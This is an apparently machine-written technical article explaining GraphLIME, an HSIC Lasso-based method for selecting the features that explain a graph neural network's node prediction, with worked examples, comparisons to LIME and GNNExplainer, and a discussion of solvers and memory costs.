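# GraphLIME: explaining a graph neural network's prediction by selecting features around a node

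## Graph neural networks and explanation by a local surrogate

GraphLIME (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) is a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks, which compute a prediction for each item from its own data and the data of the items linked to it. GraphLIME adapts an older method, LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

In the typical case, a citation graph, the items are research papers, and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. People have labelled a few of the papers by topic, and a graph neural network trained on those labels assigns one of the remaining papers to the topic "Genetic Algorithms". If a reader wants to know which words led to that label, GraphLIME returns a short list, perhaps "mutation" and "crossover", with a score for each word.

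### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes, which represent entities, and links (more commonly called edges), which represent relations between them. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard definition. Each node has a row of numbers called its features. In node classification, the task that GraphLIME addresses, a model predicts a label for every node. The target node is the one whose prediction someone wants to explain.

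Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on two citation graphs. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven classes, which *A Graph Convolutional Network Composition Framework for Semi-supervised Classification* (2020) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Each of Cora's 1,433 features records whether a particular word occurs in the paper. Pubmed has 19,717 papers, 44,338 links and three classes, which are experimental, type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Its 500 features are TF/IDF values, which rise with the number of times a word occurs in the paper and fall with the number of papers that contain it.

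Most graph neural networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours, combines them with its own and transforms the result. The graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, does this with one formula:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

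Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is node $i$'s row of numbers after $l$ layers, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is its original features. $N(i)$ is the set containing node $i$ and its neighbours, and $d_i$ is the size of that set. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer turns its output into a probability for each class. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's two-layer network with 16 hidden numbers per node has 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 weights. The network applies the same weights to every paper, so reading them will not show which words mattered for one paper.

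A small example shows how far the network's view extends. Take four papers in a chain, A–B–C–D, with one feature each, and set all weights to 1. Counting each paper as its own neighbour, A and D have size 2 and B and C have size 3. After one layer, A holds a mixture of its own feature and B's, while B holds a mixture of A's, B's and C's. The next layer mixes A's numbers with B's, and C's feature arrives at A through B. Working the sums through, the output at A is

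$$0.417\,x_A + 0.340\,x_B + 0.136\,x_C$$

and $x_D$ does not appear. Kipf and Welling state the general rule: with K layers, a node's output depends on the nodes at most K steps away. A two-layer network's prediction therefore rests on the two-hop neighbourhood, meaning the target node and every node that at most two links separate from it. One small exception follows from the formula. The link between C and D counts towards C's size, and without it the coefficient of $x_C$ would be 0.167, so D's presence makes a slight difference even though D's words make none.

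Kipf and Welling also measured how much the links contribute. They trained the same two-layer network without the neighbour sum, so that each paper's predicted label depended only on its own words. Over 100 runs, this network's accuracy averaged 55.1% on Cora, against 81.5% with the links, and 71.4% on Pubmed, against 79.0%. With the links, a paper's predicted label can thus depend on words that occur only in nearby papers.

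Mixing in the neighbours' numbers helps most when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite. Navuluru and colleagues give a common measure, the fraction of links that join two nodes with the same label:

$$h_{\text{edge}} = \frac{\text{number of links between same-label nodes}}{\text{number of links}}$$

If A, B and C in the chain are papers on genetic algorithms and D is a theory paper, two of the three links join papers of the same class, so homophily is 0.67. This value needs careful interpretation because it depends on how many classes there are and how common each one is. Random links among seven equally common classes would give a value of about 0.14. Navuluru and colleagues add that homophily can vary between neighbourhoods, and that linked nodes can share labels while their features differ. They also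 note that standard message passing implicitly assumes homophily and performs worse where it is absent.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work with any classifier, since it only needs to submit inputs and record outputs. It fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the classifier's outputs near one input, and a person reads the surrogate instead of the classifier. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains that all such methods assume the relation between features and output is simple enough near the input for a simple model to capture.

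For a text, the procedure runs as follows.

1. LIME represents the document as a row of ones, one for each word in it, and makes many altered copies in which a random selection of the words is missing.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each copy a weight, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that stay close to the original count for more.
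4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using at most K words. Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, picks the words, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.
5. The user reads the coefficients. A positive one marks a word as evidence for the class, a negative one as evidence against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole as one minimisation:

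$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

$f$ is the classifier and $G$ is the set of candidate simple models. Each altered copy appears twice, as $z$ in the form the classifier accepts and as $z'$ in zeros and ones. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and for text it rules out any model with more than K words. An explanation is "locally faithful" to the extent that $\mathcal{L}$ is small, meaning that the simple model gives nearly the same outputs as the classifier on copies close to the original. Copies far from the original have weights near zero, so disagreement between the two models there adds little to $\mathcal{L}$.

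Suppose a paper contains "mutation" and "fitness", and the classifier gives "Genetic Algorithms" a probability of 0.9 with both words present, 0.7 with "mutation" alone, 0.3 with "fitness" alone and 0.1 with neither. A linear model with a constant of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.6 for "mutation" and 0.2 for "fitness" reproduces all four outputs. Each coefficient is therefore the amount by which deleting that word lowers the probability.

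Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone who checked only the classifier's accuracy would have missed this problem.

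### From LIME to graphs

Huang and colleagues object that LIME does not account for the links. In the chain example, LIME would delete words from paper A and check A's label, but it would not change the words in B and C, which together carry more than half of the total coefficient in A's output (0.476 of 0.893). It is also unclear what a "nearby" input means on a graph. Yuan and colleagues count this among the main difficulties for surrogate methods, because graph data are discrete and a small change to a set of links has no obvious definition.

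Their other objection is that a linear surrogate may misrepresent a network that is strongly nonlinear even close to the target node. Suppose the classifier in the two-word example instead gives 0.9 when both words are present and 0.1 otherwise. With the four cases weighted equally, the best linear model has a constant of −0.1 and a coefficient of 0.4 for each word. It misses each of the four outputs by 0.2, and its coefficients don't show that the words raise the output only when they appear together. Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation in 2016, and noted that LIME can estimate its own error on the altered copies and show it to the user. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of two classes separated by a curved boundary, but the drawing doesn't measure how nonlinear a trained graph network is around a real paper.

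Like LIME, GraphLIME fits a local surrogate, but it uses different data and a different model. It uses the real nodes around the target and the network's predictions for them instead of altered copies of the target, and it replaces the linear model with HSIC Lasso, a nonlinear method for selecting features. Huang and colleagues used the nodes within two hops of the target. Yuan and colleagues consider the network's number of layers a reasonable choice for this distance, which fits the way message passing limits which nodes can affect the target.

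The main alternative at the time was GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, had published the year before. It fits no surrogate. It searches for a small part of the graph, and a small set of features, from which the network itself still makes the same prediction. Ying and colleagues express the aim as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

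$$\max_{G_S, F}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S^F)$$

$Y$ is the predicted label, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $G_S$ is the selected part of the graph and $X_S^F$ contains the selected features of its nodes. For a trained network the first term is fixed, so the task is to find the links and features that make the prediction least uncertain.

Trying every subgraph would take far too long, so GNNExplainer gives each link a mask, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each link by its mask, runs the network on the result and adjusts the masks by gradient descent. Another mask does the same for features. Penalties keep the selection small, and at the end the method drops links with low mask values. In Ying and colleagues' illustration, a network predicts that a person will like basketball, and the explanation is a group of the person's friends who enjoy ball games, along with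 a few of those friends' features.

Yuan and colleagues object that masks of this kind introduce values the original graph does not contain, such as a link at 40% strength, and that these can add new meaning or noise that affects the explanation. Huang and colleagues instead criticise GNNExplainer for concentrating on graph structure more than on finding useful features, and for considering only the target node's predicted label, where GraphLIME also uses the neighbours'. Yuan and colleagues, however, fault GraphLIME for explaining only features, since they consider nodes and links more important for graph data. GraphLIME at least gives the reader who asked about words an answer in words, though the accuracy figures on Cora suggest that words alone can be only part of the reason for a label.

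### Faithfulness and stability

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, still find no consensus on what makes a graph explanation good. Two properties come up in most of the work on this question, and each has several definitions.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. A common test removes the selected features and checks whether the prediction changes, as it should if they mattered. A second test keeps only those features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting scores Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, and a good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. The two tests can give conflicting results. If a network labels a paper "Genetic Algorithms" whenever it contains "genetic" or "evolutionary", and the paper contains both, then "genetic" is sufficient for the label but not necessary,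 because removing it doesn't change the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) requires both sufficiency and necessity and combines the two scores by their harmonic mean, so 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gives only 0.18.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, bring in the surroundings of the input as well. They take the target node $u$ together with slightly altered versions of it, a set $\mathcal{K}$, and measure unfaithfulness as

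$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \big\lVert f(\mathcal{G}_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, \mathcal{G}_{u'})) \big\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{u'}$ is the part of the graph that the network uses for $u'$, and $t$ sets to zero whatever the explanation $E_u$ leaves out of the target's own features and links. The formula compares the network with itself on a reduced input. LIME's local faithfulness compares the network with a surrogate. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other, and a claim that an explainer is "faithful" means little until one knows which measure stands behind it.

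Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Agarwal and colleagues measure it by slightly changing the target's features or rewiring a few of its links, without changing the predicted label, and then computing the distance between the old and new explanations. Nerini and colleagues use "stability" to mean repeatability, which they test by running the explainer twice on the same input and comparing the results. Any method without a random step gets a perfect score on that test, even if one added citation would completely change its list of words. Neither kind of stability implies faithfulness, since a method that returned the same five words for every paper would be perfectly stable in both senses.

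## How GraphLIME selects features

GraphLIME runs the trained network once on the unaltered graph. It then compares the predictions for the target node and the nodes around it with those nodes' features, and picks the features that vary most closely with the predictions. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence, scores how closely two quantities vary together. HSIC Lasso uses these scores to select a short list of features.

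HSIC and HSIC Lasso are both older than GraphLIME. Arthur Gretton, Olivier Bousquet, Alex Smola and Bernhard Schölkopf introduced HSIC in 2005, in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. Makoto Yamada, Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues introduced HSIC Lasso in 2012, in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, which *Neural Computation* published in 2014. Yamada also co-wrote the GraphLIME paper.

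### Collecting nodes and predictions

The user chooses a target node, a number of hops N and the number q of features to return. GraphLIME collects every node in the target's N-hop neighbourhood. Huang and colleagues call this step sampling, although no nodes are drawn at random. For each of these n nodes, GraphLIME records the row of features $x_i$ and the prediction $y_i$, which is the probability that the network gives to one class.

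For paper A in the chain A–B–C–D, the papers within two hops are A, B and C, so the data have three rows. Each row pairs a paper's own words with a prediction that also depends on its neighbours' words. C's prediction depends partly on D's words, which appear nowhere in the data.

Unlike LIME, GraphLIME does not weight by distance, so the target's own row counts no more than the row of a paper two citations away.

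### Similarity tables

From n nodes with d features each, GraphLIME builds d + 1 tables of n rows and n columns. Such a table, called a Gram matrix, holds a similarity for every pair of nodes. The table $K^{(k)}$ compares nodes on feature k alone, and the table $L$ compares them on their predictions:

$$K^{(k)}_{ij} = g_{\sigma_x}(x_{ik} - x_{jk}), \qquad L_{ij} = g_{\sigma_y}(y_i - y_j), \qquad \text{where } g_\sigma(t) = e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

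Here $x_{ik}$ is node i's value for feature k, and g is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when two nodes have the same value and falls towards 0 as their values move apart. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how fast it falls. Huang and colleagues give no value for either width.

Two adjustments make the tables comparable. Centring subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column and adds back the overall mean, so that every row and column sums to zero. In matrix form this is $HKH$, with $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Normalising then divides the table by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

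$$\bar K^{(k)} = \frac{HK^{(k)}H}{\lVert HK^{(k)}H\rVert_F}, \qquad \bar L = \frac{HLH}{\lVert HLH\rVert_F}$$

The normalised criterion, NHSIC, multiplies two such tables entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$\text{NHSIC}(f_k, y) = \text{tr}(\bar K^{(k)}\bar L) = \sum_{i,j} \bar K^{(k)}_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

Here $f_k$ is the column of feature k's values across the n nodes. The sum is large when pairs of nodes with similar values of the feature also have similar predictions, and pairs with different values have different predictions. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when a non-constant variable is compared with itself.

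An example with three nodes shows what this measures that ordinary correlation does not. Let the feature take the values −1, 0 and 1, and let the predictions be 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is exactly 0, because the prediction falls and then rises as the feature grows. With both widths set to 1, the tables are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.61 & 0.14\\ 0.61 & 1 & 0.61\\ 0.14 & 0.61 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.61 & 1\\ 0.61 & 1 & 0.61\\ 1 & 0.61 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

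and after centring and normalising they become

$$\bar K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.53 & -0.09 & -0.44\\ -0.09 & 0.18 & -0.09\\ -0.44 & -0.09 & 0.53\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.17 & -0.33 & 0.17\\ -0.33 & 0.67 & -0.33\\ 0.17 & -0.33 & 0.17\end{pmatrix}$$

The nine products add up to about 0.26, so NHSIC detects a dependence that correlation misses. This value depends heavily on the kernel width. Halving $\sigma_x$ to 0.5 raises it to 0.63, and doubling $\sigma_x$ to 2 lowers it to 0.06. A wide kernel makes the method nearly linear, because $\exp(-t)$ is close to $1 - t$ when $t$ is small. With that substitution, NHSIC becomes the squared correlation, which is 0 here.

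With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. Huang and colleagues cite this property, but it holds for the true distribution, and GraphLIME only estimates HSIC from the nodes it collected. According to the 2012 paper, which assumes independent samples, the estimate approaches the true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Papers in a citation neighbourhood are not independent samples, because the network computes the predictions for A and B partly from the same words.

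### The HSIC Lasso objective

Scoring features one at a time would fill the list with near-duplicates. If "mutation" scores well, "mutations" probably will too. HSIC Lasso therefore fits all the features together, by approximating the table of predictions with a weighted sum of the feature tables:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \bar L - \sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\rVert_F^2 + \rho\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k \qquad \text{with all } \beta_k \ge 0$$

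The second term is the Lasso penalty, which is $\rho$ times the sum of the coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is feature k's score, and GraphLIME returns the q features with the highest scores.

The weights apply to similarities between nodes, so the fitted sum approximates how alike two nodes' predictions are and gives no prediction for any single node. LIME's surrogate, by contrast, is a small classifier that someone can run. A negative $\beta_k$ would therefore mean that nodes alike on feature k tend to have different predictions. Yamada and colleagues (2012) rule out negative coefficients because they would make the selected features hard to interpret.

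Multiplying out the square shows how the method trades relevance against redundancy. Every normalised table has length one, so the objective equals

$$\frac{1}{2} \;-\; \sum_{k}\beta_k\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,y) \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,m}\beta_k\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,f_m) \;+\; \rho\sum_k\beta_k$$

The first sum rewards features that depend strongly on the predictions. The double sum penalises giving weight to two features that depend on each other. Yamada and colleagues place HSIC Lasso in a family of methods with these two aims, called "minimum redundancy maximum relevance". Older methods in the family choose features greedily, one at a time, and can end up with a poor combination. The objective above is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

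A rule for a single coefficient follows directly. Hold all the others fixed and differentiate with respect to $\beta_k$. The term in the double sum with m = k contributes $\beta_k$ itself, because a feature's NHSIC with itself is 1, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\text{NHSIC}(f_k,y) + \beta_k + \sum_{m\ne k}\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,f_m) + \rho = 0$$

Solving for $\beta_k$, and replacing any negative result with zero, yields

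$$\beta_k = \Big[\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,y) \;-\; \sum_{m\neq k}\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,f_m) \;-\; \rho\,\Big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. A feature's score is its own dependence on the predictions, less what it shares with the other selected features, less a fixed charge. Since nothing in the rule can add to the first term, a feature whose NHSIC with the predictions is below $\rho$ can never enter the list.

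Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2016) prove in *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* that when no two features depend on each other, the middle term vanishes and HSIC Lasso ranks the features exactly as sorting them by NHSIC would. The joint fit differs from such a sort only in how it treats overlap between features.

### Features that are 0 or 1

Cora's features are all 0 or 1, and for such features the Gaussian kernel simplifies away. Let x be a column of zeros and ones, let z be the same column with its mean subtracted, and let $c = \exp(-1/2\sigma_x^2)$ be the similarity of two nodes that differ. Two nodes that agree have similarity 1, so

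$$K = c\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + (1-c)\left[xx^\top + (\mathbf{1}-x)(\mathbf{1}-x)^\top\right]$$

Centring turns $\mathbf{1}$ into zero, x into z and $\mathbf{1} - x$ into −z. That leaves $HKH = 2(1-c)\,zz^\top$, and dividing by the norm removes the constant in front:

$$\bar K = \frac{zz^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

The width $\sigma_x$ has dropped out. For two 0/1 columns with centred versions z and w,

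$$\text{NHSIC} = \frac{(z^\top w)^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2} = r^2$$

where r is their ordinary correlation. The result makes sense, because a variable with only two values cannot have a curved relation to anything. It also puts the penalty on a familiar scale. With $\rho = 0.1$ and predictions of 0 or 1, a word must have a correlation of more than 0.32 with the predictions, in either direction, to have any chance of selection.

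Correlations of that size easily arise by chance in small neighbourhoods. Shuffling a word's occurrences at random over n nodes gives an average squared correlation of 1/(n − 1) with the predictions. For six nodes this average is 0.2, which is twice the penalty, and for 500 nodes it is 0.002.

The same algebra shows why GraphLIME uses the normalised criterion. The 2012 version of HSIC Lasso used plain HSIC, but Yamada and colleagues normalised it in 2016 because a larger HSIC does not necessarily mean a stronger association. Without normalisation, the value for a 0/1 word is proportional to $r^2\lVert z\rVert^2$, and $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is largest for words that occur in half of the nodes. Among 100 nodes, a word in 50 of them would score about 25 times as high as a word in one, even if both had the same correlation with the predictions. However, plain HSIC gave slightly more accurate results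 on one of Yamada and colleagues' benchmarks, which predicts the activity of a gene in rat eyes.

A network's predictions are probabilities, so the output width $\sigma_y$ still matters. For example, if six papers have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a word occurs only in the first three, the squared correlation between the word and the predictions is 0.93, and NHSIC with $\sigma_y = 1$ is 0.94. The two scores are close because probabilities differ by at most 1, and a kernel of that width is nearly linear over that range. A very narrow kernel is worse because it makes each paper similar only to itself, so any word that varies at all scores $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$, whichever papers contain it.

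### An example with six papers

Suppose the neighbourhood has six papers. The network puts the first three in the class "Genetic Algorithms" and the last three in other classes, with full confidence, so y = 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The vocabulary has four words and $\rho$ is 0.1.

| Word | Occurrence in papers 1–6 | NHSIC with y | NHSIC with word A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
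| B | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | none | none | 0 |

Word A matches the predictions perfectly and gets a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For B, the rule gives 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.05, which becomes 0. B is a fairly good guide to the predictions, but A already accounts for what B has in common with them. For C, the rule gives 0.11 − 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 = −0.09, which also becomes 0. These three values satisfy the rule together, and since the problem is convex, they are the optimum.

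Word D occurs in every paper, so every entry of its Gram matrix is 1. Centring turns them all into 0, and the matrix can't be normalised because its norm is 0. Software has to treat the result as a matrix of zeros. D's score is therefore 0 whatever the network does with the word, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a word is unused.

Scores also depend on which other words are in the vocabulary. Without word A, B's score rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, even though neither the network nor the papers' use of B has changed. B and C happen to be uncorrelated, so C gets 0.11 − 0.1 = 0.01.

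When the vocabulary includes A, only A has a positive score. If the user asks for three words, the coefficients don't determine which of B, C and D should fill the other two places. A smaller $\rho$ would not help, because A accounts for everything that B and C could contribute.

### What the kernel adds

The strongest support for replacing LIME's linear surrogate with HSIC Lasso comes from the tests that the 2012 paper ran on artificial data. In one of them the output was

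$$Y = X_1 \exp(2X_2) + X_3^2 + E$$

where E is random noise, and the other 997 of the 1,000 features had no effect. $X_3$ resembles the three-node example, with a U-shaped relation and no linear correlation. HSIC Lasso selected good features over 30 runs, while sparse additive models, which assume that each feature contributes separately to the output, did poorly.

HSIC Lasso's gains were uneven on real data. Yamada and colleagues selected 50 features from each of six image and gene-activity datasets and trained a classifier on them. On AR10P, a set of face images, the classifier's accuracy was 84.8% with HSIC Lasso's features and 74.5% with those of mRMR, the standard greedy method. On TOX, a gene-activity dataset, accuracy was 78.1% with HSIC Lasso and 80.4% with a rival kernel method. These datasets have between 100 and 210 samples, about as many as there are nodes in a moderately sized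 citation neighbourhood, but their features take many values and their samples do not influence one another.

Because Cora's word features are 0 or 1, the feature kernel can make no difference. HSIC Lasso also does not describe interactions between words, another kind of nonlinearity, because each table compares nodes on one word and the objective only adds tables together. The earlier classifier gives 0.9 when a paper contains both "mutation" and "fitness" and 0.1 otherwise. For four papers, one for each combination of the words, each word's NHSIC with the predictions is 1/3, the words are uncorrelated, and both score 0.23 with $\rho = 0.1$. GraphLIME therefore selects the right words but, like the linear model, does not show that they affect the prediction only in combination.

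If the probability is instead 0.9 when a paper contains exactly one of the two words, each word on its own has zero correlation with the predictions. Both coefficients are then 0, and GraphLIME returns neither word, even though the prediction depends only on these two words. The success with $X_1\exp(2X_2)$ is consistent with this, because Y there depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ individually as well as jointly.

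*TACENR* (2026) later compared HSIC Lasso with linear methods for explaining the row of numbers that a graph model computes to represent a node, before any label. It used HSIC Lasso to pick a tenth of the features, up to 100, and then fitted a linear regression to them. For most of the models tested, the results were comparable to those of plain linear regression, Lasso and Ridge (a regression that shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero). *TACENR* adopted plain linear regression because it gives every feature an explicit coefficient. The comparison somewhat understates what the kernel can do, since the final linear regression could not have used a U-shaped relation even if HSIC Lasso had found one.

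Pubmed's TF/IDF features take many values, so the kernel can capture nonlinear relationships there. How much nonlinearity it captures depends on the kernel width $\sigma_x$ and the scale of the features. Both papers on HSIC Lasso rescale each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and use a width of 1, and the 2012 paper found that classification accuracy was not very sensitive to the width. Huang and colleagues don't describe any rescaling. If TF/IDF values differ by only a few hundredths and the width is 1, the kernel is close to linear on Pubmed too.

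For classification, the 2012 paper's output kernel compared samples by whether they had the same class label, and this clearly outperformed a Gaussian kernel on the labels. GraphLIME instead uses a Gaussian kernel on probabilities. The 2012 result probably does not apply to GraphLIME, because the numbers that stand for class labels are arbitrary, whereas a probability of 0.8 really is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. Probabilities also preserve differences in confidence between papers with the same predicted label.

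### The solver

If each n × n table is written out as one long column of n² entries, HSIC Lasso becomes an ordinary Lasso regression with n² rows and one column per feature. The six papers give 36 rows, and 500 papers give 250,000. Any Lasso solver that can keep the coefficients non-negative can solve it. The 2012 paper used one called the dual augmented Lagrangian method. *N3LARS* (2014) reformulated the problem so that non-negative least angle regression could solve it, and GraphLIME also uses that method.

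Efron, Hastie and colleagues introduced least angle regression in *Least Angle Regression* (2004). The method starts with all coefficients at zero and finds the column that correlates most strongly with the output. It raises that column's coefficient until a second column correlates equally well with the part of the output still unexplained. It then changes both coefficients together, keeping their columns' correlations equal, until a third column's correlation matches theirs. On a medical dataset with ten variables, this took ten steps, while a related method that advances in tiny increments took 6,000.

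In HSIC Lasso, the correlation that the solver tracks for feature k is

$$c_k = \text{NHSIC}(f_k,y) - \sum_{m}\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,f_m)$$

and the solver stops when the highest $c_k$ has fallen to $\rho$. For the six papers without word A, B starts at 0.5 and C at 0.11. Raising B's coefficient lowers $c_B$ and leaves $c_C$ alone, so the two meet when $\beta_B$ reaches 0.39. Both coefficients then rise by the same small amount, about 0.01, which brings both values down to 0.1. The result is 0.4 for B and 0.01 for C, the same scores that the rule gave.

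Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, count convexity among GraphLIME's main advantages and say that it gives more stable results than non-convex methods such as GNNExplainer. This is fair for repeated runs on the same input, but a convex problem can have several equally good solutions, and small neighbourhoods make that likely. If a second word occurs in exactly the same papers as A, only the sum of their scores is fixed, at 0.9, and every way of dividing it between them gives the same objective value. Over six papers, a 0/1 word can produce at most 31 different non-zero tables, because there are 62 patterns that vary and each has the same table as its reverse (z and −z give the same product). If more than 31 words vary within the neighbourhood, at least two must share a table, and the order in which the software examines them can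 determine which one is listed.

### Masking by the links

After the first step, the basic method compares every pair of nodes in the neighbourhood without using the links between them. Huang and colleagues mention an option that does use the links. Let A be a table with a 1 for each linked pair and for each node with itself, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying K and L by A, entry by entry, keeps only the similarities between directly linked nodes.

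The option has a side effect. If the six papers are linked in a chain (paper 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on), with both widths set to 1 and the mask applied before centring, as in the formula, word C's NHSIC with the predictions jumps from 0.11 to 0.95. Word D occurs in every paper, but its table is no longer all zeros, and its NHSIC is 0.99. The mask puts zeros in the same 20 of the 36 positions in every table, and this shared pattern dominates the comparison. The argument that the width drops out for 0/1 features also no longer holds. Centring before masking would at least keep D's table at zero.

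### Software and cost

Much of the practical use of GraphLIME relies on an unofficial PyTorch implementation. Its documentation uses two hops and $\rho = 0.1$. The code requires a network that outputs the logarithms of the class probabilities, and it returns one coefficient for every feature, so the user chooses q. So far it reproduces only one of the original experiments, which tests whether an explainer ignores noise features. Toyokuni and Yamada built their node-selecting version on this code, although Yamada co-authored the original method. They tried three general-purpose optimisation libraries, scikit-learn, SPAMS and CVXPY, as solvers.

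The effect of a given $\rho$ depends on the exact objective that the software minimises. The 2016 paper leaves out the factor of ½, so its penalty of 0.2 corresponds to $\rho = 0.1$ here. The Lasso in scikit-learn divides the squared error by twice the number of rows. Six papers give 36 rows, so entering 0.1 uncorrected amounts to $\rho = 3.6$. Every coefficient would then be zero, because no NHSIC exceeds 1. Multiplying all the normalised tables by n before the fit cancels the division by the number of rows.

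Memory is the main constraint. Storing one n × n table for each of the d features takes n²d entries, so a Cora paper with 500 nodes in its neighbourhood needs 500 × 500 × 1,433, or about 358 million. At eight bytes per number, a single explanation takes 2.9 gigabytes, and a neighbourhood twice as large needs four times as much. The 2012 paper described the direct approach as impractical for more than about 1,000 samples with 10,000 features.

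Developers of HSIC Lasso have reduced its memory use in several ways. According to the *Releases* page for pyHSICLasso, the official package from the Japanese research centre RIKEN AIP, switching from eight-byte to four-byte numbers halved the memory and made the program about 30% faster. The 2012 paper avoids storing the tables by rounding the difference between two feature values to one of 4,096 levels and looking up the kernel value whenever it is needed. The 2016 paper replaces each n × n table with a much smaller n × b table that approximates it, a technique called the Nyström approximation. With b = 20, the Cora example shrinks to 14 million numbers. In the largest test, on 15,328 proteins with more than a million features, b = 10 cut the memory requirement from about 1.5 petabytes to one terabyte.

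The official package now defaults to a block version, which splits the nodes into small blocks, compares them only within each block and repeats this for several random orderings. Blocks of 20 with three orderings reduce the 358 million entries to 43 million. Because the orderings are random, two runs can differ slightly, which doesn't happen with the ordinary version.

These approximations are unnecessary for Cora's 0/1 words, because each normalised table is $zz^\top/\lVert z\rVert^2$ and a program can store just the column z instead. For 500 papers, all 1,433 columns take about 717,000 numbers, and the table of predictions adds 250,000. The NHSIC of two words is exactly their squared correlation, and the NHSIC of a word with the predictions is exactly $z^\top \bar L z/\lVert z\rVert^2$.

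## What follows from the formula about a selected feature

A high score means that, among the nodes GraphLIME collected, pairs with similar values of the feature also tend to have similar predictions, beyond what the other selected features account for. Published interpretations of the output often claim more than this. Arguments below without a citation are deductions from the formula, not published findings.

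### How people read the output

Huang and colleagues describe the selected features as the "most representative" ones and the explanation as "locally faithful" to the target's prediction. In *Graph Attention Networks Unveil Determinants of Intra- and Inter-city Health Disparity*, Liu, Fan and Mostafavi (2022) call the selected features "determinants" of disease. They linked adjacent census tracts in five US counties and trained a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, to predict which of four prevalence levels each tract has for obesity, diabetes, cancer or heart disease. They ran GraphLIME on every tract and combined the scores for each county. For obesity in Wayne County, Michigan, the top five features were the share of people over 65, the share of minorities, income, how widely residents travel and the number of restaurants. They suggest their results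 could help cities decide where to place facilities.

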